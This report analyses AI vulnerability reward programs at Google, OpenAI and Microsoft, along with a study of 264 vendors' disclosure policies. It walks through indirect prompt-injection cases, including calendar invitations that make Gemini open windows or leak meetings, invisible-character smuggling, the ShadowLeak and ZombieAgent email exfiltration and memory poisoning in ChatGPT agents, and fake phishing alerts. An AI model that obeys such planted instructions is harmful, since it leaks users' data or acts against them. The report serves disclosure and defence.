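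When Google's staff can't reproduce a reported attack, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts. If it does work at that rate and the attempts are independent, an engineer who tries 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it work, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. An attacker who sends the same text to 10,000 people can expect it to work on about 100 of them. Failing to reproduce an attack after a dozen attempts is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless.

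Google hoped to find ways to collect the technical details it needed to reproduce reports without compromising users' privacy. It set no minimum success rate, though OpenAI has since adopted one.

In the first year, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to mitigate the problem. That rate was similar to the rate across all of Google's reward programs, which suggests that AI reports are not unusually poor. The rate doesn't show how many of the other reports were wrong, out of scope or hard to reproduce.

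Google paid more than $50,000 for these reports, or around $360 for each one it received. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced just over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards. That is about $5,700 per report. Google presumably invited skilled researchers, but the event suggests that the first-year total was small more because of who was looking, and under what rules, than because serious flaws were scarce.

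Researchers also asked when they could publish, and Google said that AI bugs follow the same rules as other bugs. Anyone who wants a reward must give the company time to fix the problem, but Google does not try to control what researchers disclose. In its words, "we buy bugs, not silence". Two years later, it decided to publish its best-paid reports automatically.

### One panel for both kinds of report

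Google announced a separate reward program for AI on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Two Google managers, Parsons and Bennett, conceded that the scope of the old rewards "wasn't always clear" and that Google's handling of AI abuse had confused people (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*). The new program covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

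A single panel now judges both abuse and security reports about AI and pays the highest reward available in either category, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. This is a sensible way to handle prompt injections, which are hard to classify. Researchers no longer lose money if their finding is classified as abuse, and they don't have to argue about whether a calendar assistant that follows a stranger's instructions has a bug.

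The program has eight categories, labelled S1, S2 and A1 to A6, presumably for security and abuse. The rewards also depend on the product. The flagship tier includes Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. The standard tier includes AI Studio, Google's coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications, while most other AI features fall into a third tier. SecurityWeek gives these maximums for the two best-paid categories:

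| Category | Flagship | Standard | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions: changing a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration: leaking private information without the user's approval | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

Bonuses for novelty and the quality of the report can raise a single reward to $30,000.

Model theft and phishing enablement earn much less, up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Phishing means tricking people into giving up information or money. Google's category covers it only when the attacker plants web code that persists on a Google-branded page and reaches other users, the page lacks a warning that a user wrote the content, and the trick is convincing. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With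 Rewards Up to $30,000* gives the same $5,000 cap for context manipulation, a lasting change to the victim's AI environment.

The remaining three categories cover less serious ways to bypass access controls, unauthorized use of paid or restricted features, and attacks that persistently stop another user's product from working. Google may pay as little as $100 for the last category in a standard product, according to VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*.

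Press accounts disagreed about whether prompt injection was in scope. SecurityWeek reported that it was excluded, along with jailbreaks, while TechRadar listed it among the vulnerabilities that the program covers. They could both be right if Google is paying for what an injection causes. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo for the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference, describes the program as covering data exfiltration and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection. An injection that only changes what the assistant writes is a content issue, which Google wants people to report through the feedback tools in its products because it doesn't consider a reward program the right format for such issues.

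### Rating the three findings

Finding A, the jailbreak in a user's own account, earned nothing under the 2023 criteria and earns nothing now.

Finding B, the web page that makes an assistant omit a heater's safety recall, had a better chance of a reward in 2023. Google excluded misleading content only in a user's own session, and here a stranger causes it in someone else's. The rules' wording on responses used to make decisions that affect users could also cover the shopper, though Google probably had in mind tools that feed automated decisions, such as one that screens applications. Under the 2025 rules, Finding B is a content issue because it changes no account and leaks no data.

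This is hard to reconcile with the Google Maps example. Flooding Maps with fake reviews misleads shoppers without stealing anything, and Google treats a technique for doing so as a reportable abuse risk. A technique for reliably hiding recalls from an assistant's summaries would mislead shoppers in much the same way. One difference is that Google can set a fairly clear standard for a genuine review, but it would have to decide case by case whether planted text had made a summary go wrong.

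Google's rules are clearer than Microsoft's if the assistant also saves the planted text to its memory. Google's context manipulation category covers lasting changes, while Microsoft would have to decide whether saving it was a privileged action.

Finding C, the theft of a user's mail, qualifies as data exfiltration, which pays up to $15,000 for a flagship product. It could also qualify as a rogue action because the agent sends mail from the victim's account, and the panel would then apply the $20,000 maximum. Google's maximum reward is therefore higher for rogue actions than for data exfiltration. Microsoft's consumer Copilot program has roughly the opposite order, since a Critical information disclosure earns more than a Critical inference manipulation.

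### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

The best-documented report about Gemini came before the 2025 program. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. The attacker sends the victim an email, calendar invitation or shared document containing instructions. The instructions take effect only when the victim asks the assistant a question, such as what meetings they have this week. In one demonstration, the victim then thanked the assistant, and it opened the apartment's windows. In others, it turned on the boiler, streamed video of the victim over Zoom, or sent the subject of a private email to the attacker's server.

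Google had tried to prevent this sort of escalation. Gemini divides its work among specialised agents, and the calendar agent isn't allowed to launch the agent that controls the home. But the calendar agent passes its output to a central model that can launch any of them, and that output included the attacker's text. The severity of a malicious invitation therefore depended on everything connected to Gemini, not just the calendar.

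The researchers rated the scenarios by adapting a risk standard for cars. They scored the financial, operational, safety and privacy impact of each attack and kept the highest of the four scores. For likelihood they averaged six scores, covering the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time, and how much the victim had to do. A table then combined impact and likelihood into these ratings:

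| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening the windows, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Toxic content, turning on the boiler, switching the lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The paper reports that 73% of the threats are High or worse. Ten of the 14 threats have those ratings, which is 71%. The 73% figure fits if the researchers counted two versions of the Zoom attack separately, which would make it 11 of 15. Some of the ratings are debatable. Opening the windows is rated Critical because someone could photograph the resident through them, while the more obvious danger, a burglar getting in, would have made it only Very high.

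Disinformation is the scenario closest to Finding B, and it received the lowest rating. Nassi and colleagues scored its impact as negligible, although their scale lists disinformation as an example of minor impact. A minor impact would have raised the risk from Low to Medium. Even these researchers, who wanted the industry to take such attacks more seriously, gave little weight to a false answer, though they did include it in their scale.

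None of the six likelihood scores measures how often the model follows the injected instructions. A rating of "very likely" means the attack is cheap, quick and needs only ordinary behaviour from the victim. An attack that worked once in a hundred tries could get the same score as one that worked every time, so these ratings don't solve the problem that Google's triage staff described.

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop mitigations. By 26 June it had asked them to publish its response, and the paper came out in August. In that response, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video, using only their own accounts as targets. Google nevertheless acted on the report by requiring users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, improving its detection of suspicious links,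 and adding a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It then tested these defences against the original attacks and many variations.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that their proposed mitigations, which overlap with Google's, would reduce every risk to Medium or below. The estimate depends heavily on their assumption that an attacker would then need specialist knowledge, a cluster of powerful processors and several months of preparation. These requirements give an average likelihood score of 1.17, just under the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". If the attacker could prepare in less than a month, the score would be 1.33 and email theft would return to High.

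### A second leak through the calendar

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo published another attack that began with a calendar invitation. The Hacker News reported that when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings for a day into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. Many companies' calendar settings allowed the attacker to see the new event.

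The attack combines data exfiltration with a change to the victim's calendar, so it would fit either of Google's two best-paid categories. Google mitigated the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Miggo said that the theft required no action from the user, but the user had to ask about their schedule. Nassi and colleagues scored such routine questions as standard interaction and reserved their top score for attacks that need no interaction. Google's reward categories for theft and rogue actions don't make this distinction, which seems right for an assistant meant to answer such questions.

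Miggo's attack also shows how to use an attack's route to decide whether a report is a duplicate. Like several of the earlier attacks, it came in through an invitation, but the data left through a calendar event instead of a web link, so Google's improved link detection would not have stopped it. A vendor that compared only how the attacks got in would have closed Miggo's report as a duplicate and left the calendar event route unfixed.

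### The hidden characters that Google declined to fix

Google took a different view of a finding by Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail. Some characters are invisible on screen but remain in the text that a language model reads. An attacker can use them to send an invitation that looks normal in the calendar while Gemini reads out something else. According to the researcher's own notes, *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* (by vict0ni), Gemini could be made to give a false organizer, description and meeting link even if the victim hadn't accepted the invitation.

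FireTail reported the ASCII smuggling vulnerability to Google on 18 September 2025 (BeyondMachines, *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*), less than three weeks before the new reward program. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* also reported that Google would not fix it. Both accounts of Google's reasoning come from FireTail, so Google's reply may have included more.

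Google's position has some merit. Anyone can already send an invitation with a misleading title, and this attack neither takes data nor changes the account unless the victim then does something unwise. The attack wouldn't meet the definition of a rogue action or data exfiltration, and the phishing category covers planted web code rather than a false sentence from Gemini.

But readers can see a misleading title. With hidden characters, the victim hears a false organizer's name from an assistant they trust and can't find the attacker's text by looking at the event. Google's older abuse rules gave weight to whether a victim would notice an attack and whether an attacker could repeat it at scale. An attacker could send these invitations to thousands of people. On those criteria, the report had a reasonable case for at least a small reward as an abuse risk.

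Ordinary code can remove invisible characters before the model reads the text, so Google also can't easily cite the endless number of possible wordings as a reason not to fix the flaw. DeepSeek and Grok were also vulnerable in FireTail's tests, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack. Removing the characters wouldn't stop someone from writing a false organizer's name in visible text, but the victim could then see it too.

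## OpenAI's separate programs for security and safety reports

Google sends security and abuse reports about its AI products to one panel, while OpenAI runs two programs. OpenAI opened the first, for security vulnerabilities, in 2023. On 25 March 2026 it added the Safety Bug Bounty, for harmful issues that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Both run on Bugcrowd's platform.

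The security program excluded most reports about model behaviour from the start. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An older version of the program's rules, which OpenAI published on Bugcrowd, made an exception for prompts and responses with a directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope, so a prompt that let an attacker steal a user's email could qualify. Under the same rules, OpenAI paid nothing for P5 (Informational) findings but promised researchers a detailed explanation if it downgraded their report.

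### What the safety program accepts

The most relevant category in the new program covers attacker text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. OpenAI also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, covered products include the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and connectors, which let ChatGPT read from services such as Gmail. The maximum reward is $7,500.

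Other categories mostly protect OpenAI itself. They include responses that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason, and ways to evade a ban or bypass controls against automated accounts.

A finding must also have a clear remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI as saying it will pay for bug fixes but not for "general product improvements". For prompt injection, this favours reports that identify a specific attack route that OpenAI can block, such as an agent's ability to send private data to an unfamiliar website without asking the user.

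Staff from both programs triage the reports and may move them between programs "depending on scope and ownership". A researcher who chooses the wrong program therefore doesn't have to start again. But the boundary is unclear for data theft. OpenAI lists data exfiltration through a hijacked agent under safety, yet tells researchers to use the security program for issues that give users unauthorized access to data. Stealing mail through an agent arguably fits both descriptions. Google's panel pays whichever reward is higher in such cases, but OpenAI doesn't promise this in its announcement.

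### Jailbreaks and the biology exception

Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are prompts that produce rude language or information anyone could easily find with a search engine. Jailbreaks that produce dangerous information are a harder case, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI should probably accept reports of them.

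OpenAI pays for some safety reports through private campaigns on particular harms, and has made one of these, the Bio Bug Bounty, permanent. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that the top reward goes to a universal jailbreak, a technique that consistently gets a model to produce restricted biological information. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

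This arrangement avoids some of the problems that led Google to exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI can define a harmful answer more easily when it considers only one subject, and it reserves the top reward for a universal technique so that it doesn't pay that amount for every new wording. But the non-disclosure agreement probably limits what outsiders can learn from the results.

### Rating the three findings

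Neither public program pays for Finding A, the jailbreak in a user's own account. If the jailbreak consistently defeated the biological safeguards and the finder had joined the Bio Bug Bounty, the finder could earn $50,000.

Finding B, the web page that makes an assistant omit a heater's safety recall, doesn't fit the hijacking category because the assistant leaks nothing and takes no action beyond writing its answer. But OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy. Omitting the recall could plausibly lead to a fire. The remedy is harder to specify, unless the attacker's text was invisible on the page and OpenAI could remove such text before the model reads it. Finding B therefore has a slightly better chance of a reward here than under Microsoft's or Google's current rules, though only at OpenAI's discretion.

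Finding C, the theft of a user's mail, clearly belongs in the hijacking category. It qualifies for a reward of up to $7,500, but only if the attack works at least half the time.

### The 50% rule

OpenAI requires an agent hijack to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Microsoft and Google set no minimum rate, so researchers have to guess how reliable an attack needs to be. A published minimum lets researchers check whether an attack qualifies before they report it. It also excludes flukes, since someone could otherwise run an attack 200 times and submit a recording of the one success.

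The threshold makes reports much easier to check, which would help with the failed reproductions that Google described. If an attack works half the time and the attempts are independent, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. The threshold also makes a fix easier to test. If the attack still worked half the time, it would fail seven times in a row less than 1% of the time, so seven straight failures are good evidence that something has changed.

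But an attack that is inconvenient to test can still be dangerous. Suppose an email makes an agent leak its user's mail 40% of the time. This attack does not meet OpenAI's rule, yet an attacker who gets five independent attempts against the same person has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6^5) of succeeding at least once. The following table compares this attack with others, again assuming independent attempts.

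| Success rate per attempt | Meets the 50% rule | At least one success in five attempts | Expected victims among 1,000 people, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 97% | 500 |
| 40% | No | 92% | 400 |
| 10% | No | 41% | 100 |
| 1% | No | 5% | 10 |

Real attempts may not be independent, but that does little to justify the rule. For example, an attack might always work on people who phrase their requests a certain way and never on anyone else. If 40% of people use that phrasing, sending each person five emails gains the attacker nothing over sending one, but the attacker would still get into about 400 of 1,000 mailboxes.

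The announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts OpenAI makes, and a small number can give the wrong result. If an engineer makes ten, an attack with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times and failing the test, while an attack with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of passing.

A better rule would lower the required success rate as the harm increases. An attack that empties a mailbox one time in ten is worse than one that reliably adds a silly event to a calendar. Under the 50% rule, OpenAI can still fix a flaw without paying for it, but researchers who know they won't be paid have less reason to document or report it.

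### ShadowLeak and the disputed success rate

Two reports by the security firm Radware show how these rules might apply to real cases, though both came before the safety program. The first, *ShadowLeak*, concerns Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that gathers sources for several minutes and then writes a report. It describes how an attacker could email someone who had connected Deep Research to Gmail. When the user asked for research on the day's mail, the agent read the attacker's email and sent personal details from other messages to the attacker's server. The user saw no sign of the theft, and an employer's network defences couldn't detect it either, because the data left from OpenAI's servers.

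Radware reported a 100% success rate in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a rate of 50% for what seems to be the same attack. It reproduces part of an attack email from 2025 without naming the researchers, but the email and the user's request match those that Radware had published. Radware had submitted an improved version a day after its first report, and OpenAI may have tested a different version of the email or the model, so both figures could be correct.

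By OpenAI's figure, ShadowLeak would have barely met the later threshold. At a 45% success rate, the same theft of personal data would not have met it. Radware's email also included instructions for the agent to retry failed steps, so what looked like one attempt to the user could include several. An attack's success rate therefore depends partly on how much the attacker instructs the agent to retry.

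### ZombieAgent and what it means to fix a report

Radware reported ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced the finding on 18 September.

Eight days later, Radware reported a way around the fix. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Bugcrowd reproduced the new attack on 30 September and forwarded the report to OpenAI, which fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after Radware reported it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* confirms that Radware published its account on 8 January 2026.

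In ShadowLeak, the agent added stolen information to a web address and opened it, which sent the information to the attacker's server. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses in this way. In ZombieAgent, the attacker got around this restriction by supplying a set of complete addresses. The agent leaked the information through its choice of which ones to open, without changing any of them.

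OpenAI had reason to expect this. Security researcher Johann Rehberger points out in his Embrace The Red blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he described the same basic idea in 2023. OpenAI marked the ShadowLeak report resolved even though the fix left open a publicly known variation of the attack.

"Resolved" was still accurate in the narrow sense that the reported attack no longer worked. But a ChatGPT user would reasonably take it to mean that a malicious email could no longer make the agent send their mail to a stranger, which wasn't true until at least December. This is why some researchers argue that individual fixes give false assurance. OpenAI was right to block ShadowLeak as soon as it could, since waiting for a complete solution would have left users exposed to a known attack. It could have avoided some of the confusion by stating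 which route it had closed and which related routes remained open.

Radware also showed with ZombieAgent that a malicious file could put instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so that the data theft continued in later conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by stopping ChatGPT from using its memory after a connector in the same chat, but the researchers found that it could still use its memory first and then a connector. They also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice, although no data left the account. This second attack resembles Finding B in that the victim gets a misleading answer, but OpenAI would find it easier to treat as a harmful action because the agent changed the user's stored information.

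In January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* described a broader defence against this route than a ban on changing addresses. An agent can automatically open a web address only if a separate crawler, which has no access to users' data, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning.

Rehberger considers the defence a significant improvement, but warns that small leaks are still possible, that OpenAI's developers have to apply it in every product, and that it does not address the injection itself. OpenAI acknowledges this last limit and calls the work "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix". That is a sensible description, but it is hard to record in a bounty platform's status field.

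### ChatGPhish

Permiso, another security firm, reported a less severe attack a month after the safety program opened. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* explains that text an attacker added to a web page could make ChatGPT end its summary of the page with a fake security alert. The alert contained a link chosen by the attacker, or a QR code that opened the attacker's site on the user's phone. ChatGPT also loaded images from the attacker's server, which revealed the user's IP address, some details of their browser and the time of the summary.

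The dispute lasted a month, and these dates and replies come from Permiso's account:

- **29 April 2026:** Permiso submitted its first report through Bugcrowd.
- **30 April:** OpenAI marked it Not Reproducible because it lacked sufficient detail.
- **1 May:** Permiso submitted a revised report with more steps and screenshots. The report was first classified as Not Applicable, then marked as a duplicate of an earlier one.
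- **7 May:** Permiso's timeline records a follow-up request to clarify the wider impact.
- **29 May:** Permiso published its findings.

The timeline includes no further explanation from OpenAI. Weaknesses in Permiso's first report may partly explain its reception. Permiso claimed cross-site scripting in the title, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in someone else's web page, but dropped the claim from the revised title, and the published demonstrations don't show cross-site scripting. OpenAI could reasonably have asked for better evidence.

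The later answers are more puzzling, because "Not Applicable" suggests that the finding isn't a valid report for the program, while "duplicate" suggests that OpenAI already knew about the issue. Both could be true if OpenAI had rejected the earlier report, but an outside researcher can't check this. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded from the timeline that OpenAI apparently hadn't fixed the problem.

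ChatGPhish falls between Findings B and C. An IP address is much less sensitive than a mailbox, and the victim has to follow the link or scan the code before the attacker can steal a password. Permiso's post gives no success rate, so it isn't clear whether the attack would meet the 50% rule. But OpenAI could plausibly fix it with a discrete change, by not loading images from a summarized page and by labelling links that came from the page. The report had a good case for the safety program's case-by-case rewards, even if the attack didn't count as hijacking an agent.

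OpenAI's January defence has little relevance to the fake alert. It prevents an agent from putting private data in a web address, but a link to a phishing site can be public and contain no private data. OpenAI explicitly says that the defence doesn't guarantee that a page won't mislead the user.

Permiso's decision to publish is also debatable. Under its older rules, OpenAI told researchers to keep details confidential until it gave permission, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Permiso published after 30 days, and its timeline doesn't mention permission. By Project Zero's reasoning, the Not Applicable label weakened the case for keeping the details secret. But the duplicate label suggested the issue was real, and Permiso published the text it had used in its demonstrations, which attackers could copy. It could have warned users about fake alerts without including that text.

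### The November 2026 reward increases

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced larger rewards for its security program. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* identifies that program as the Security Bug Bounty, so the announcement didn't raise the safety program's $7,500 maximum.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. OpenAI had previously raised the limit for exceptional critical findings from $20,000 to $100,000. That limit still applies before bonuses, which can now bring the total to about $172,000. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings rose more than fourfold on average.

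Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for reporting it rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure includes bonuses and matches the $30,000 base multiplied by 1.30 for a priority feature, 1.15 for a high-quality report and another 1.15, apparently for loyalty. Without these bonuses, the reward would be at most $30,000, more than four times the old amount.

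These increases make the choice between programs much more important. Before November, the $6,500 reward for an account takeover was slightly less than the safety program's maximum. Now, the researcher can earn up to $7,500 if OpenAI treats Finding C as a safety issue, but the base reward could be four times that if OpenAI moves the report to the security program and rates it Critical.

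## What 264 AI vendors accept and refuse, and the reasons they give

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI publish unusually detailed rules about flaws in AI products. Most AI companies publish much less, and more than a third give researchers no way to report a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. The title quotes Google's explanation for sending some reports to its abuse program. The paper counts what vendors accept and refuse, and records their reasons for refusing. Those reasons help explain why vendors have so often treated prompt injection as an informational finding.

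### How the study worked

Piao and colleagues took their vendors from product lists that the market research firm Gartner keeps for software buyers. They used nine categories, including chatbots, coding assistants and data science platforms, and counted each company once. The sample includes the largest AI companies, but probably too few small firms that build on someone else's model. The definition of an AI vendor excludes companies that only put a chatbot on their website, although the sample includes travel sites such as Tripadvisor and Skyscanner.

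The researchers used search engines to look for each vendor's policy, and also checked bounty platforms, the vendor's website and security.txt, a standard file in which websites list a security contact. They found 168 policies or contact pages, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. They divided the AI passages into 422 short units and labelled each by subject, such as a justification for an exclusion. To check the labels, two of them separately labelled the same random sample of 100 units. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One researcher then labelled the rest.

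Piao posted the study in September 2025 and a revised version in January 2026, ahead of USENIX Security 2026. A June 2026 poster by Piao and colleagues summarises the same data. The policies studied therefore date from August 2025 at the latest, before Google set up its single panel for AI reports and OpenAI opened its safety program. The study still lists OpenAI among the vendors that accept AI reports only through a separate channel that offers no reward.

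A more serious limitation is that the study covers written policies, not how vendors handle reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy doesn't mention AI flaws. Conversely, a vendor that lists prompt injection as in scope may close most of the reports it receives. The researchers also couldn't read the rules of private bounty programs.

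### Most vendors don't mention AI

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors by how they approach AI flaws:

| Approach | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifies how to report AI flaws, and takes at least some reports | 46 | 17% |
| Has a policy or contact address that doesn't address AI flaws | 115 | 44% |
| Refuses all reports of AI flaws | 7 | 3% |
| Has no reporting channel | 96 | 36% |

The first and third rows add up to 53 vendors with a stated position on AI. The study's headline count is 48, or 18%, but the difference is too small to matter much.

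The companies that build the models do better than the rest. About half mention AI flaws, and only 8% have no channel for reporting flaws. Among data science platforms, 68% have none, perhaps because outsiders can't easily reach these products to attack them. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product built on another company's model may not know whose model it is, and the seller may be unable to change the model. Piao and colleagues want sellers either to forward such reports to the model's developer or to disclose which AI services they use, so that researchers can report the flaw themselves.

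If a vendor has no reporting channel, it may never hear about a flaw. In a survey by Bugcrowd (2026), 65% of hackers said they had kept a vulnerability to themselves because there was no clear way to report it. The survey wasn't specific to AI products, and Bugcrowd sells reporting channels, but the finding is plausible because few people will spend long looking for a way to give a vendor free help.

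### Results and techniques

The 48 policies that mention AI flaws refer to particular types 140 times. These are some of the types that matter most for prompt injection, with the number of times vendors put each in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization (doing what only someone else may do) | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
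| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, with at most 14 of the 264 vendors taking any position on prompt injection by name. The counts are more reliable than the percentages in the paper's text, which gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as 17% in one place and 14% in another. The count is one out of seven, or 14%.

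Vendors agree on whether to accept flaws they define by result, such as access to another customer's data, but disagree on those they define by technique, such as prompt injection. A prompt injection that opens another customer's files fits both definitions, so a vendor could refuse it under one rule and accept it under another. Researchers would therefore do better to name the file access in the report's title and describe the injection in the second paragraph.

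Piao and colleagues offer two readings of this pattern. The first is that AI flaws fit into existing policies, because a vendor should pay to stop a data leak whether the cause is SQL injection or prompt injection. The only difference is that people expect AI companies to prevent harmful content, whereas nobody expects a spelling checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. The second is that AI flaws need their own rules, partly because the people who receive the reports can't patch a model as they would patch a program. The first reading is convincing for stolen data but less convincing for false or harmful answers, because an AI model writes those answers itself, while a spelling checker only corrects what a person has written.

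The row for harmful or insecure output is hard to interpret because it seems to combine two different problems. Harmful output usually means objectionable content, such as an insulting answer. Insecure output handling means that another program uses the model's answer without checking it, and may even run it as code. Vendors have long treated the second problem as a vulnerability, so they probably agree more than the even split suggests.

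### Five reasons for refusing a report

Piao and colleagues found five main reasons for putting AI flaws out of scope. A vendor can give more than one.

| Reason | Vendors | An example from a policy |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | "no measurable security impact" (Asana) |
| Expected behaviour | 7 | "acceptable behavior from LLM models" (Skyscanner) |
| Poor reproducibility | 5 | "cannot consistently be reproduced" (Meta) |
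| Low risk, which the vendor accepts | 4 | "a security/usability trade-off" (GitHub) |
| No possible patch | 2 | "cannot be fixed directly" (OpenAI) |

Whether these are good reasons depends on the product. Suppose a travel company's chatbot reads hotel reviews and answers questions about them. A hotel owner plants text in a review, and the chatbot tells a customer that a mediocre hotel is the best in town. This is a variant of Finding B, the missing safety recall. The company later turns the chatbot into an agent that can also read the customer's mail and send messages. Someone plants different text in a review, and the model makes the same mistake, but this time the agent emails the attacker a scan of the customer's passport, which is a variant of Finding C.

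**No demonstrable impact** is usually a fair objection to a report about the chatbot. The hotel owner learns nothing about the customer and can't book anything in their name. The customer may waste money on a bad room, but a researcher can hardly prove that in a bug report, and the vendor sees only an overenthusiastic paragraph. With the agent, the researcher can use a test account to show the passport scan arriving in the attacker's inbox. If the researcher shows only that the agent can be made to write something silly, the objection still applies, but as a request for better evidence. Priceline, another travel company, considers AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way".

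**Expected behaviour.** Anyone who builds a chatbot on a language model should expect it to be wrong sometimes and to be swayed by what it reads. If the company has told customers this, it can reasonably call the hotel recommendation a known limitation. The same argument fails for the agent because a model can behave as expected while the product built on it is vulnerable. In an SQL injection, for example, the database behaves as expected, and the vulnerability is in the software that passes it a stranger's text as a command. The travel company may likewise expect its model to follow planted text, but its customers don't expect the agent to mail their passports to strangers.

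**Poor reproducibility.** A chatbot that praises the wrong hotel once in fifty conversations may just have made a mistake, and an engineer who can't reproduce the result has little evidence to investigate. But an agent is very unlikely to send a passport scan to a stranger by accident, so one recorded case is good evidence of an attack. The agent's logs may also show what it read and sent.

**Low risk.** A chatbot that ignored everything in the reviews would be useless to travellers, so a few undeserved recommendations may be acceptable. But with the agent, the company gets a more attractive product while the customer bears most of the risk of identity theft.

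Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) reports some evidence that the risk is often not low. Cobalt, a security testing firm, rated about one in three of its findings in AI products as high risk, compared with about one in eight in other systems. Cobalt benefits if customers worry about AI. Its AI findings can include ordinary flaws in the surrounding software, so the figures don't measure the risk of prompt injection itself. But they make it hard to justify accepting the risk of AI flaws as a class without assessing each one.

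**No possible patch.** Only two vendors give this reason, which is surprising, since it is the biggest difference between prompt injection and an ordinary bug. It describes the chatbot's problem fairly well. The company can filter out some planted text, but beyond that it relies on the model's judgement about which sentences in a review to trust. Engineers can change more parts of the agent, such as its access to the mailbox while it reads reviews. Even if there were nothing to change, the lack of a patch wouldn't make the vulnerability less severe.

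Cobalt's customers had resolved 38.4% of the serious findings from tests of AI products. That was the lowest rate for any type of system but nearly double the rate a year earlier, which suggests that fixes are difficult but possible. According to Help Net Security, the obstacles are that fixes often depend on the company that supplies the model, too few staff understand both security and AI, and security processes are still new.

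### Why older guidelines treated these findings as informational

All five reasons work reasonably well for a chatbot that only writes text. A vendor who accepted them would close the report about the hotel owner's trick as informational, but none of them justifies closing the report about the passport. Older guidelines make sense if they were written for text-only chatbots, and they went out of date when companies gave the same models private data and tools.

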